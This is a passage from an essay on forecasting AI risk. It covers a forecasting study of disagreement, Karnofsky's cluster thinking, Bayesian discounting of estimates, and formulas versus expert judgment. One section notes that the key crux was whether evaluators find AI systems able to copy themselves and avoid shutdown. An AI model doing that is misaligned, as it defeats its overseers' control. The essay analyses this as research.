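A precise probability can itself hide an assumption. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 25% might have strong evidence, a quarter of it for extinction and the rest against, or almost no evidence, split in the same proportion. Lohn writes the first case as 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, and the second as 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty could likewise reflect detailed knowledge or very little. Reporting all three of Lohn's figures would show which, although people would still have to guess them.

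### A test with 22 people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether numbers show where people disagree about AI. It describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Eleven participants (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven (AI safety researchers and generalists) were concerned about it.

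Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. They and the researchers produced about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than Carlsmith's definition.

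The researchers chose the most promising cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider the catastrophe if that event happened. A crux scored well if its answer was uncertain and would greatly change the forecast. The researchers also calculated how much closer each answer would bring the two sides.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If a group did find this, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned side's. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by about 5%, from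 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two sides also had different cruxes. Apart from METR's findings, the most informative questions for the concerned group were whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds and whether major powers would go to war. For sceptics, the most informative questions were whether superforecasters would change their minds and whether technologies able to cause extinction would appear. Each group gave great weight to the future opinions of people it trusted. This may be sensible, since those people would probably have seen new evidence, but it does not identify a premise that anyone could investigate now. Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. For example, the median participant in either group would have learned nothing from whether AI raised US economic growth above 4% a year.

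The groups' forecasts barely changed during the project. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the policy response to AI risk rather than the debate. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because both sides could summarize the other's arguments well.

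The numbers showed where some of the disagreement lay. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow, including how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a broader set of very bad outcomes, 40% among the concerned and 30% among sceptics.

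Using numbers therefore helped more with finding the disputed premises than with reducing the dispute. The evidence is limited, since the researchers selected the 22 participants for their disagreement, no comparison group debated without numbers, and participants did not estimate how several cruxes together would affect their forecasts. Consistency also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. After the report, several of the same researchers published an article on belief updating in AI risk debates in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

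Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group had learned when each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody switched sides.

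The AI participants also disagreed about arguments like Carlsmith's. Sceptics emphasized that extinction would require many fairly unlikely things to go wrong, and one concerned participant replied that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. More generally, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. Adding more premises would probably not have brought the two groups much closer to agreement.

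## The cluster-thinking objection

The sceptics in that study doubted that arguments with several steps help with forecasting. Holden Karnofsky defended a similar doubt in 2014, while working at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. His post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* distinguishes trusting one chain of guesses (sequence thinking) from weighing several perspectives (cluster thinking). The post is about donations, but its argument applies to any decision that rests on such a chain.

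### Two charities

Karnofsky imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds that people will eventually colonize space.

A sequence thinker comparing a vaccination charity with a space colonization charity estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. For the vaccination charity, she halves her first estimate because the evidence may be too rosy, and halves it again because the organization may be incompetent. For the space charity, she multiplies the improvement in the odds of colonization by the number of lives colonization would be worth, and divides by the cost. She cuts the result by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record. These cuts leave 1/8,000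 of the original estimate, compared with a quarter for vaccination. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which could easily be true if colonization means trillions of lives.

A cluster thinker uses the same facts and also calculates expected values. The calculation for vaccination counts strongly in its favour because it is unlikely to be badly wrong. The calculation for space research counts only a little because she doesn't trust it, even after the cuts. The quality of the organization, expert opinion and the track record all favour vaccination, and she is fairly confident about each, so she chooses vaccination.

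The sequence thinker includes doubt in the calculation, where a large enough number can outweigh it, while the cluster thinker limits how much the whole calculation can influence the decision. In Karnofsky's example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

The cap depends on how *robust* an argument is, or roughly how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and thought. If a calculation is robust enough, people using either style will accept it. Karnofsky also recommends *regression to normality*, which means that the stranger the action an argument supports, the more robust the argument needs to be.

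The philosopher Nick Beckstead thought such a cap could be too strict. In a comment on the post, he argued that one uncertain argument about a possible nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh several confident ones about rudeness and company policy. He also worried that a transparent, well-run opera charity might beat an average vaccination charity by scoring well on more criteria. Karnofsky replied that a perspective's certainty only limits how much it can count. A moderately certain argument can count a lot if the stakes are high, and only extremely uncertain ones must stay marginal. This reply is sensible, but the cluster thinker must still judge intuitively how uncertain the meltdown argument is.

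### Reasons to distrust one chain

Karnofsky's first argument is that a single missing or badly guessed factor can ruin a chain of estimates. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that later technology will revive them. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Break Cryonics Down* lists the steps needed for revival, such as civilization surviving, the company keeping the body frozen, and scientists learning to model brain cells. Karnofsky counts ten steps, each with a probability of 50–80%.

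Hanson calculated that a 5% chance of revival was worth $125,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, which was about the highest price for cryonics at the time. If one step that he put at 80% should have been one in 100,000, the chance of revival would fall below one in a million. A commenter on Overcoming Bias found all ten steps sensible but gave the step about brain cells only 0.1%, and several others 5% or 10%. Multiplying the commenter's probabilities gives about one in 7 million (the commenter called it one in a billion).

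In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, six people estimated the chances of various ways cryonics could fail. Their estimates of its chance of success ranged from 65% to about one in 1,500. The most pessimistic person differed from the others mainly in giving a 95% chance that current methods don't preserve everything that matters, while the others gave between 0% and 60%. He had been more optimistic until he read one comment on a forum.

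These cases show that a chain can be extremely fragile. They also support the exposure argument, since the pessimist could see from the list which question separated him from everybody else. Leaving a factor out is worse than guessing it badly, because readers can't see the omission. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2010), asked whether cryonics would revive Hanson or only create a computer simulation of him. He thought a 5% chance of reviving Hanson himself would justify the purchase, but a 5% chance of a simulation and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving Hanson would not. Hanson had already covered part of this question by halving the value, because he assumed he would only half identify with the revived being.

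Karnofsky expects the factors that a model leaves out mostly to make unusual actions look better than they are. This is plausible for cryonics, where every step has to go right, but less clear for Carlsmith's six premises about AI, because leaving out a route to catastrophe would make the estimate too low.

Karnofsky also argues that successful prediction systems combine several models and don't let one outlier dominate. He cites the forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the best political forecasters draw on many kinds of information. If one component of such a system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, its designers would suspect a coding error. The success of these systems is good evidence for using more than one model, but weaker evidence for weighing the models by intuition, because many of the systems use a formula with weights set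 from past results. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the comments that there is usually no reliable past data for setting the weights on the questions funders ask.

A third argument concerns effects that nobody has listed. Karnofsky expects most of a donation's impact to come from such effects, and he thinks expert opinion and ordinary morality often indicate which conclusion the missing arguments would support. He presents this as his impression and gives no data. Expert opinion is also little help when the experts disagree, as the superforecasters and AI safety researchers did.

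His most persuasive argument is about impaired judgment. A drunk person might reason that jumping from a height is a great idea. Discounting that conclusion for drunkenness is unreliable, because the person is still drunk when choosing the discount. It is safer to follow a rule against doing anything abnormal, however good the argument seems. Sober people forecasting AI without feedback have a milder version of this problem.

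Capping the weight of each perspective does not completely remove a thinker's bias, because the same person also decides which perspectives to include and how robust they are. Beckstead pointed out that someone with ten reasons for a view can lose one and carry on unaffected. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes a justified cluster-style view for a rationalized one, and the reverse. A sequence thinker who publishes her chain of reasoning is at least easier to correct.

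### The mathematics of shrinking an estimate

Karnofsky gave a more formal version of the objection in an earlier GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He began with restaurant reviews, where most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than three averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, a belief held before seeing the evidence.

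Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that about two thirds lie between −1 and 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, and the error in this estimate has a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/s², so

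adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/s²) × X) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is therefore adjusted to 5. But extravagant claims seldom have small errors, so Karnofsky considered an error that grows with the claim. If the error s equals the estimate X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + X²), which falls as X rises above 1. The last column of the table uses a Cauchy prior of scale 1 instead of the normal prior. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but it makes extreme values far more likely.

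| Claim (X) | Error (s) | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 9.8 |

A sequence thinker might instead apply a fixed discount, allowing a 99.99% chance that a claim is worthless and multiplying its stated value by 0.0001. A claim of a million would then still be worth 100, while Karnofsky's formula would make it worth 0.000001. The fixed discount leads to what philosophers call *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens enormous harm if you refuse. If your discount is fixed, he can always name a harm large enough to make you pay.

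The formula requires knowing the prior and the size of the error, and it assumes that the error is as likely to be upward as downward. How much it shrinks big claims also depends on how fast the error grows with the claim. If the error is only the square root of the claim, the formula reduces a claim of 100 to 0.99 instead of 0.01.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that a normal distribution is wrong for cases like the mugging. Karnofsky replied in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) that his point does not depend on thin tails, because a nearly uninformative estimate should barely change a modestly informative prior of any shape. The table partly supports him. With a Cauchy prior, the adjusted value of very uncertain claims levels off at about 0.95, far below the robust estimate. But bigger claims are no longer worth less than smaller ones, and with still fatter tails, the adjusted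 value rises with the size of the claim without a cap.

The choice of prior matters just as much. David Barry, a commenter, supposed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5%, and calculated the cost per life saved at a typical charity. It was about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differed by a factor of 10. Barry later realized he had wrongly taken the $100 at face value, but the gap still shows how much the assumed spread matters.

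Karnofsky declined to state his own prior because he thought a prior based only on what he could name and justify might be much less accurate than his gut feeling. Amodei thought the formula was more useful for showing that raw estimates mislead than for calculating precise values. Readers therefore have good reason to distrust wild claims, but they can't calculate exactly how much to discount them.

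Karnofsky later extended the formula to several models at once, and Beckstead found a troubling case. If one model gives a value of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another gives 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the formula gives 1,089. That is about nine standard deviations above the first estimate and 89 below the second, so it is practically impossible under either model. Karnofsky defended the result because the first model was far more certain. Cotton-Barratt responded, more convincingly, that when two confident models disagree this much, one of them is probably badly wrong and the forecaster should re-examine the assumptions. The same advice applies to two AI timeline models whose ranges don't overlap.

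### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased, because the option that looks best is often one that was overestimated. In their simplest example, reproduced in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so on average the chooser expects to gain 0.85 but gains 0.

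The disappointment is harmless here because all three options are equally good, but it leads to bad decisions when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a funder compares a well-studied grant worth 1 with nine speculative grants, each worth 0, whose estimates have the same random errors as before. In 79% of cases, at least one speculative estimate will exceed 1, and the funder will choose a worthless grant. If she shrinks the speculative estimates with Karnofsky's formula, which halves them, this happens in 19% of cases.

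Smith and Winkler recommended a similar Bayesian adjustment, which they called "disciplined skepticism". In 2007 they corrected some of their figures because of an error in their simulation, but the corrected figures still showed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Coverage Critic (2019) contrasts the writer Luke Muehlhauser, who called the solution straightforward, with Karnofsky, who saw serious difficulties in making the adjustment formally.

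### Putting the doubts into the model

A defender of explicit models can reply that all these adjustments are formulas, and that a fuller model could include them. Ord made a version of this reply in 2011. He agreed that raw estimates need adjusting, but argued that maximizing expected value is right as long as the calculation includes the adjustments.

This has worked in at least one case with good data. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions* examines a programme in Kenya that treats drinking water with chlorine. Direct evidence suggested that it reduces deaths by about 8%, and a model based on indirect evidence suggested 3.5%. The simple average is 5.75%, but weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gave 4.6%, with about three quarters of the weight on the indirect evidence, which was more certain. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*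 applies a similar method to several charities, but concedes that the prior and the estimates are probably not normally distributed. GiveWell said in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it was mostly addressing the optimizer's curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought that many absurdly large differences between causes come from incomplete models. An analyst may count effects on future generations for space research but ignore them for vaccination, which has them too. If she made the strongest case for each, the two estimates would be much closer. Karnofsky agreed, but thought that guesses about such long-run effects vary enough to overwhelm everything else in the estimates.

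The fuller model is clearly better when people can estimate the errors from data, as they could for water. For a space charity or a forecast of transformative AI, someone has to guess the error and the prior as well as the value, and each guess can change the answer greatly. Amodei compared calculating expected values for such problems to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is possible in principle but would give bad results and little insight.

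### Discovery and abnormal futures

Karnofsky also saw advantages in sequence thinking and thought the world needed more of it. It generates unconventional ideas, and it is easier to discuss because other people can examine each step. He had at first dismissed arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, then found that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had assumed. He also thought sequence thinkers ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply than cluster thinkers, who start with reasonable views and improve less. He therefore preferred to explore with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking.

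Regression to normality is the part of Karnofsky's view that fits AI worst. He admitted that it can encourage conformity with terrible beliefs, and that most people regress to normality far too much. If AI is about to change the world drastically, people who require extra evidence for strange conclusions will act too slowly when speed matters. In 2011 comments at GiveWell, Amodei wrote that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. He thought most of the extreme technologies that worried people were poorly understood and relatively far off. That was an ordinary view at the time, and a funder who deferred to it would have started funding AI safety late. The example proves little by itself, since ordinary opinion has also rightly dismissed many predicted catastrophes.

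It is also unclear what counts as normal. Steady growth in METR's time horizons is a historical pattern, so a cluster thinker could treat it as an outside view, but a few more years of that growth would lead to a very abnormal world. The assumption that next year will resemble this year is also an outside view, and it implies little change. Karnofsky did not think his argument ruled out work on extinction risks. He accepted the rule that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of, even without precise estimates.

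Robert Wiblin, another commenter, objected that cluster thinking ignores scale. Suppose people believe the solar system is all that exists, and they give a space charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact but prefer another charity overall. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, which makes the universe 10²² times larger than people thought, but the score is still 5 and the decision does not change. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures are concentrated in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed and thought that ignoring the discovery could be quite rational. If Wiblin is right, a funder who relies on cluster thinking could make good decisions in most years and still miss the risk that mattered most.

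People working on AI safety have since used the terms for a different disagreement. In a recent online exchange, one participant described people who thought a particular policy or technical success would not matter unless a harder one followed. The participant thought the easier success was still worth pursuing, since the harder one might fail and the easier one might matter a lot anyway, and called this cluster thinking. A critic replied that a sequence thinker could add that possibility to the model. A defender of the first view answered that sequence thinkers tend to use models that are too simple and so wrongly conclude that some steps are essential. The critic doubted that anyone had shown they make this mistake more often. On Karnofsky's definition the critic is right, because both styles can include the extra possibility. They differ in whether a very uncertain possibility can decide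 the matter just because its stakes are large.

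## Formulas against experts: clinical and actuarial prediction

A cluster thinker does the final weighing in her head. Psychologists have tested this kind of weighing since the 1920s by having experts and formulas predict the same cases and comparing the predictions with the outcomes. In *clinical prediction*, an expert combines the data by judgment. In *mechanical* or *actuarial prediction*, a fixed rule or equation combines them. The two methods differ only in how they combine the data, so an expert can weigh test scores intuitively and a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient.

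### Five counsellors and a clerk

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes Meehl's account of a study by Theodore Sarbin, who compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students entering the university in 1939. In one, a clerk entered each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation. The equation's weights came from an earlier group of students, so the new grades were a fair test of it.

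Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. Besides the clerk's two numbers, they had an interviewer's notes, other test scores, measures of interests and personality, and an eight-page form about the student's life. They also met each student before term began.

Sarbin scored both methods by the correlation between predicted and actual grades, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones. For the 89 women, the counsellors scored 0.69 and the equation 0.70. For the 73 men, the counsellors scored 0.35 and the equation 0.45, so the equation accounted for about 20% of the variation in the men's grades and the counsellors for about 12%. Meehl reported in 1954 that the difference between the methods was not significant, but Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction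 Procedures* (1996) called the gap for men significant. Either way, the extra information did not visibly improve the counsellors' predictions.

Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or better. He was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime, or recovery from severe mental illness, and because many included little information about the experts' skill.

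### What the later reviews found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6–16%. Grove and Meehl describe one count in which formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and 64 were roughly tied. That count treated a study as a tie unless the gap was at least as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

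The inclusion rules favoured the experts by allowing studies in which the expert had more information than the formula. Most of the studies were of this kind, and Grove and his colleagues found none in which the formula had more. Training and experience made almost no difference to how well experts did against formulas. Experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview. The eight studies in which experts beat the formula had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and his colleagues could not identify a field in which to prefer experts.

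*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 mental health studies from 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than clinicians overall, and 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives their average correlations between prediction and outcome.

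| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap is large for job performance, but the formulas still account for only about 19% of the variation between people. The last row includes a study of 38 students in which faculty ratings predicted much better than the formula (0.74 to 0.54). Under the strictest correction for fitting formulas to chance patterns, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

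Medical diagnosis is a more serious exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared doctors' diagnoses with rules that estimate whether a patient has a disease, and found that the rules were rarely better. They usually classified more patients as healthy but missed more disease, or the reverse. A rule's results can therefore differ from a doctor's because it uses a different threshold for diagnosis, without combining the evidence any better.

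Grove and Meehl count the many ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. With AI forecasts, the model usually costs more, since building one can take a team months, while an experienced forecaster can give a date in an afternoon. A tie would therefore favour the forecaster, unless the model has other benefits, such as showing where people disagree.

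### Why formulas win

Kuncel and colleagues use the *lens model*, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, to explain why experts predict less accurately than formulas. Researchers find the average weight an expert gives each piece of information, then measure her consistency by correlating her actual predictions with the ones those weights would produce. Consistency is often fairly low in complex psychological judgments, because the expert emphasizes an interview for one applicant and a test score for the next.

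In most studies, an expert's departures from her usual weights predicted almost nothing, so her inconsistency added error rather than insight into the case. As a result, a formula that imitates an expert predicts better than the expert herself, an effect called *bootstrapping*. The formula contains only what she already believed, but applies it the same way every time.

Suppose an employer has a test score that correlates 0.5 with later performance and an interview rating that correlates 0.3, and the two correlate 0.1 with each other. The best formula gives the test almost twice the weight of the interview. The table shows how well several methods would predict performance. Both judges have a consistency of 0.75, and their deviations are random.

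| Method | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.56 |
| Equal weights | 0.54 |
| Test score alone | 0.50 |
| Best weights, but swapped between test and interview | 0.48 |
| Judge who uses the best weights inconsistently | 0.42 |
| Judge who uses the swapped weights inconsistently | 0.36 |

The first judge knows exactly how much each measure matters, yet she predicts worse than a formula with the weights reversed, and worse than someone who ignores the interview. If an employer replaced her with a formula that applied her average weights, the correlation between predictions and outcomes would rise from 0.42 to 0.56. To match that formula, her departures from it would have to correlate about 0.26 with its errors.

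Equal weights lose very little accuracy here, which was the main point of Robyn Dawes's 1979 article "The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making". A *proper* linear model has weights chosen to fit past data as closely as possible. An *improper* one gets its weights some other way, such as by setting them all equal or copying an expert. Dawes argued that improper models often beat experts, and can beat proper models when there are few past cases, because a proper model then fits chance patterns in the sample. In one of his examples, how often couples made love minus how often they argued predicted how happy they said they were.

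The earliest comparison had used such a model. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. Only the psychiatrists could call a case doubtful.

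Dawes's result holds only if someone chooses measures that are related to the outcome, knows the direction of each relationship, and puts the measures on the same scale before adding them up. Equal weights don't beat good weights when data are plentiful. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted weights did best across their studies and simple sums did less well.

The information a formula uses can be subjective. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia used a scale of 30 items, some of them highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. Phyllis Wittman, who developed the scale, used her judgment of earlier research to choose the weights. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%, even though the staff also judged how well the therapy had worked, which probably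 favoured their own predictions. In another study Meehl described, skilled readers of case notes rated various features of each case. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. The same readers' direct predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

### Broken legs and overrides

Experts sometimes know something decisive that a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on the same night nearly every week. A formula might give a 90% chance that he will go tonight, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore that estimate. Psychologists now call any such fact a *broken leg*.

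But experts see too many such exceptions. Suppose that a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100, and an expert overrides it in 20. If she chose those cases at random, the formula would be wrong in 6 of them on average. She does better than chance and corrects 8 errors, but she also overrides 12 correct predictions, so the total falls from 70 to 66. With yes-or-no predictions, overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. A real broken leg easily meets this condition, because it can be verified and makes the outcome nearly certain.

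In Melton's study of 543 students, fourteen counsellors predicted first-year grades, and eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation. The other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction first still tended to do worse than the equation, although this result was only borderline significant. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), attributes the general pattern to experts giving their own judgment too much weight and the statistics too little.

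Grove and Meehl reject using both methods as a compromise. If an equation predicts that an applicant will succeed in dental school and the committee predicts failure, the school must either admit the applicant or not. This argument is weaker for forecasts, because a forecaster who disagrees with a model's date can choose one between the model's and her own. Eli Lifland adjusted the AI Futures Model's date in this way. One of his reasons, a possible shortage of training data, is a little like a broken leg, because it is a specific fact that the model omits. His other reason, that the model may contain unknown mistakes, is a general doubt that could justify an adjustment of almost any size.

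People also reject formulas for worse reasons. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even though it forecast better than they did. This *algorithm aversion* seems to arise because people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person when both make the same mistake. In a later study, participants were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Allowing small adjustments may therefore be worthwhile if nobody would use the model otherwise.

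The aversion isn't universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. Professional forecasters of AI might be prone to the same mistake, although those who build models have chosen to take formulas seriously.

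Experiments that pair people with AI systems have produced similar results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They fell short of the better one most clearly on tasks that required a decision, and tended to beat it on tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI system usually helped when the person was better alone. When the AI system was better, adding the person usually hurt, presumably because the person couldn't tell which of its answers to reject. Today's systems are far more capable than those tested, so the averages may be out of date, but people probably still struggle to know when to override a better predictor.

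### What carries over to AI futures

Some of this literature supports forecasters who build timeline models. But the studies had many similar cases with known outcomes, which most AI timeline models lack. Researchers can follow 3,000 parolees and count how many return to crime, but they have no comparable set of cases for estimating how likely AI research is to be automated within ten years.

The superior accuracy of fitted weights does not transfer to forecasting AI futures, because fitting them requires past outcomes. METR's measurements can supply a doubling time, but they cannot show what time horizon AI would need to automate a job, because that hasn't happened yet.

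Dawes's equal weights do not solve this problem, even though they need no past outcomes. They work because errors in the weights of a sum tend to matter little, and AI timeline models are rarely sums. In the toy model of time horizons, changing the target alone could move the date by years. Dawes's method also assumes that people know which measures matter and in which direction. Forecasters disagree about this when they argue over whether AI systems will speed up AI research or whether a shortage of data will stop progress. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it, but with AI, much of the difficulty is deciding what to include in the model.

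Most of the evidence also concerns how well a method ranks cases, which is all a correlation measures. If a formula put every event exactly ten years too late, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the outcomes. A ranking is enough for an employer choosing between applicants, but a funder deciding whether a four-year programme will finish in time needs the date. The typical advantage of formulas is also small compared with the disagreements about AI. A method that is 10% more accurate would do little to settle a dispute between forecasters whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

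Defenders of models can reply that Wittman's scale beat the psychiatrists even though its inputs were subjective and she had not fitted its weights to her patients. It is the closest precedent for a model like Carlsmith's, which multiplies guessed probabilities. But Wittman took her weights from earlier studies of which patients recovered, and she could later check the scale against outcomes. Carlsmith had no earlier cases of large-scale power-seeking by AI systems to draw on, and readers have no outcomes to check his numbers against.

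Grove and Meehl also answer the objection that statistics cannot apply to a unique case. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and may choose a revolver with one bullet or a revolver with five. He should care about the odds even though he will play only once. By the same reasoning, a one-off event like the automation of AI research can have a meaningful probability. But the prisoner knows how many bullets each revolver holds, so the example doesn't show that a model can estimate that probability.

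The finding about consistency carries over much better to AI forecasting. Forecasters of AI are inconsistent too, as Carlsmith was when his estimate changed with his mood. If a forecaster writes down her premises and the rule for combining them, her inputs may still change, but the same inputs will always give the same answer, and she can see which input changed. She could also use bootstrapping, giving dates for 50 imagined worlds that differ in, say, how fast time horizons grow, how much is spent on chips and how much AI helps researchers, then fitting a formula to her answers. The formula would remove some of the noise in her dates but keep all of her mistaken beliefs, and nobody could measure how much it had improved the dates.

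Simple rules for combining several people's judgments also remain usable, because they need no fitted weights. Grove and Meehl thought that a formula built from the pooled opinions of local experts would almost certainly do as well as those experts and probably somewhat better. Neumann et al. (2021) likewise list the judgment of subject experts as one possible source of weights for decisions such as hiring. A funder with five forecasts of the same event could commit, before reading them, to using their median. She would then be less likely to overweight the forecast she read last or already agreed with. The choice of rule still matters, as the dispute over geometric and ordinary averages showed, and no rule can remove an error that all five forecasters share.

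Short-range questions about AI come closest to the conditions of the original studies, because the answers arrive soon enough to compare forecasters with a simple formula, such as extending the trend. Forecasters could also record each time they override the formula and why, to learn how often the override was justified.

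## Experiments on breaking questions into parts and on decision aids

In the studies of clinical prediction, a formula replaced an expert. Someone who builds a model of AI progress still makes the judgments herself, and the model only organizes them. Researchers have tested this kind of help by giving some people an explicit procedure, having others judge without it, and comparing both groups' judgments with a known answer.

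The simplest procedure, *decomposition*, is to break a quantity into parts, estimate each part and recombine the estimates. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of the circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, but they would also say it is between 1,000 and 100 million. Decomposition tries to use such partial knowledge.

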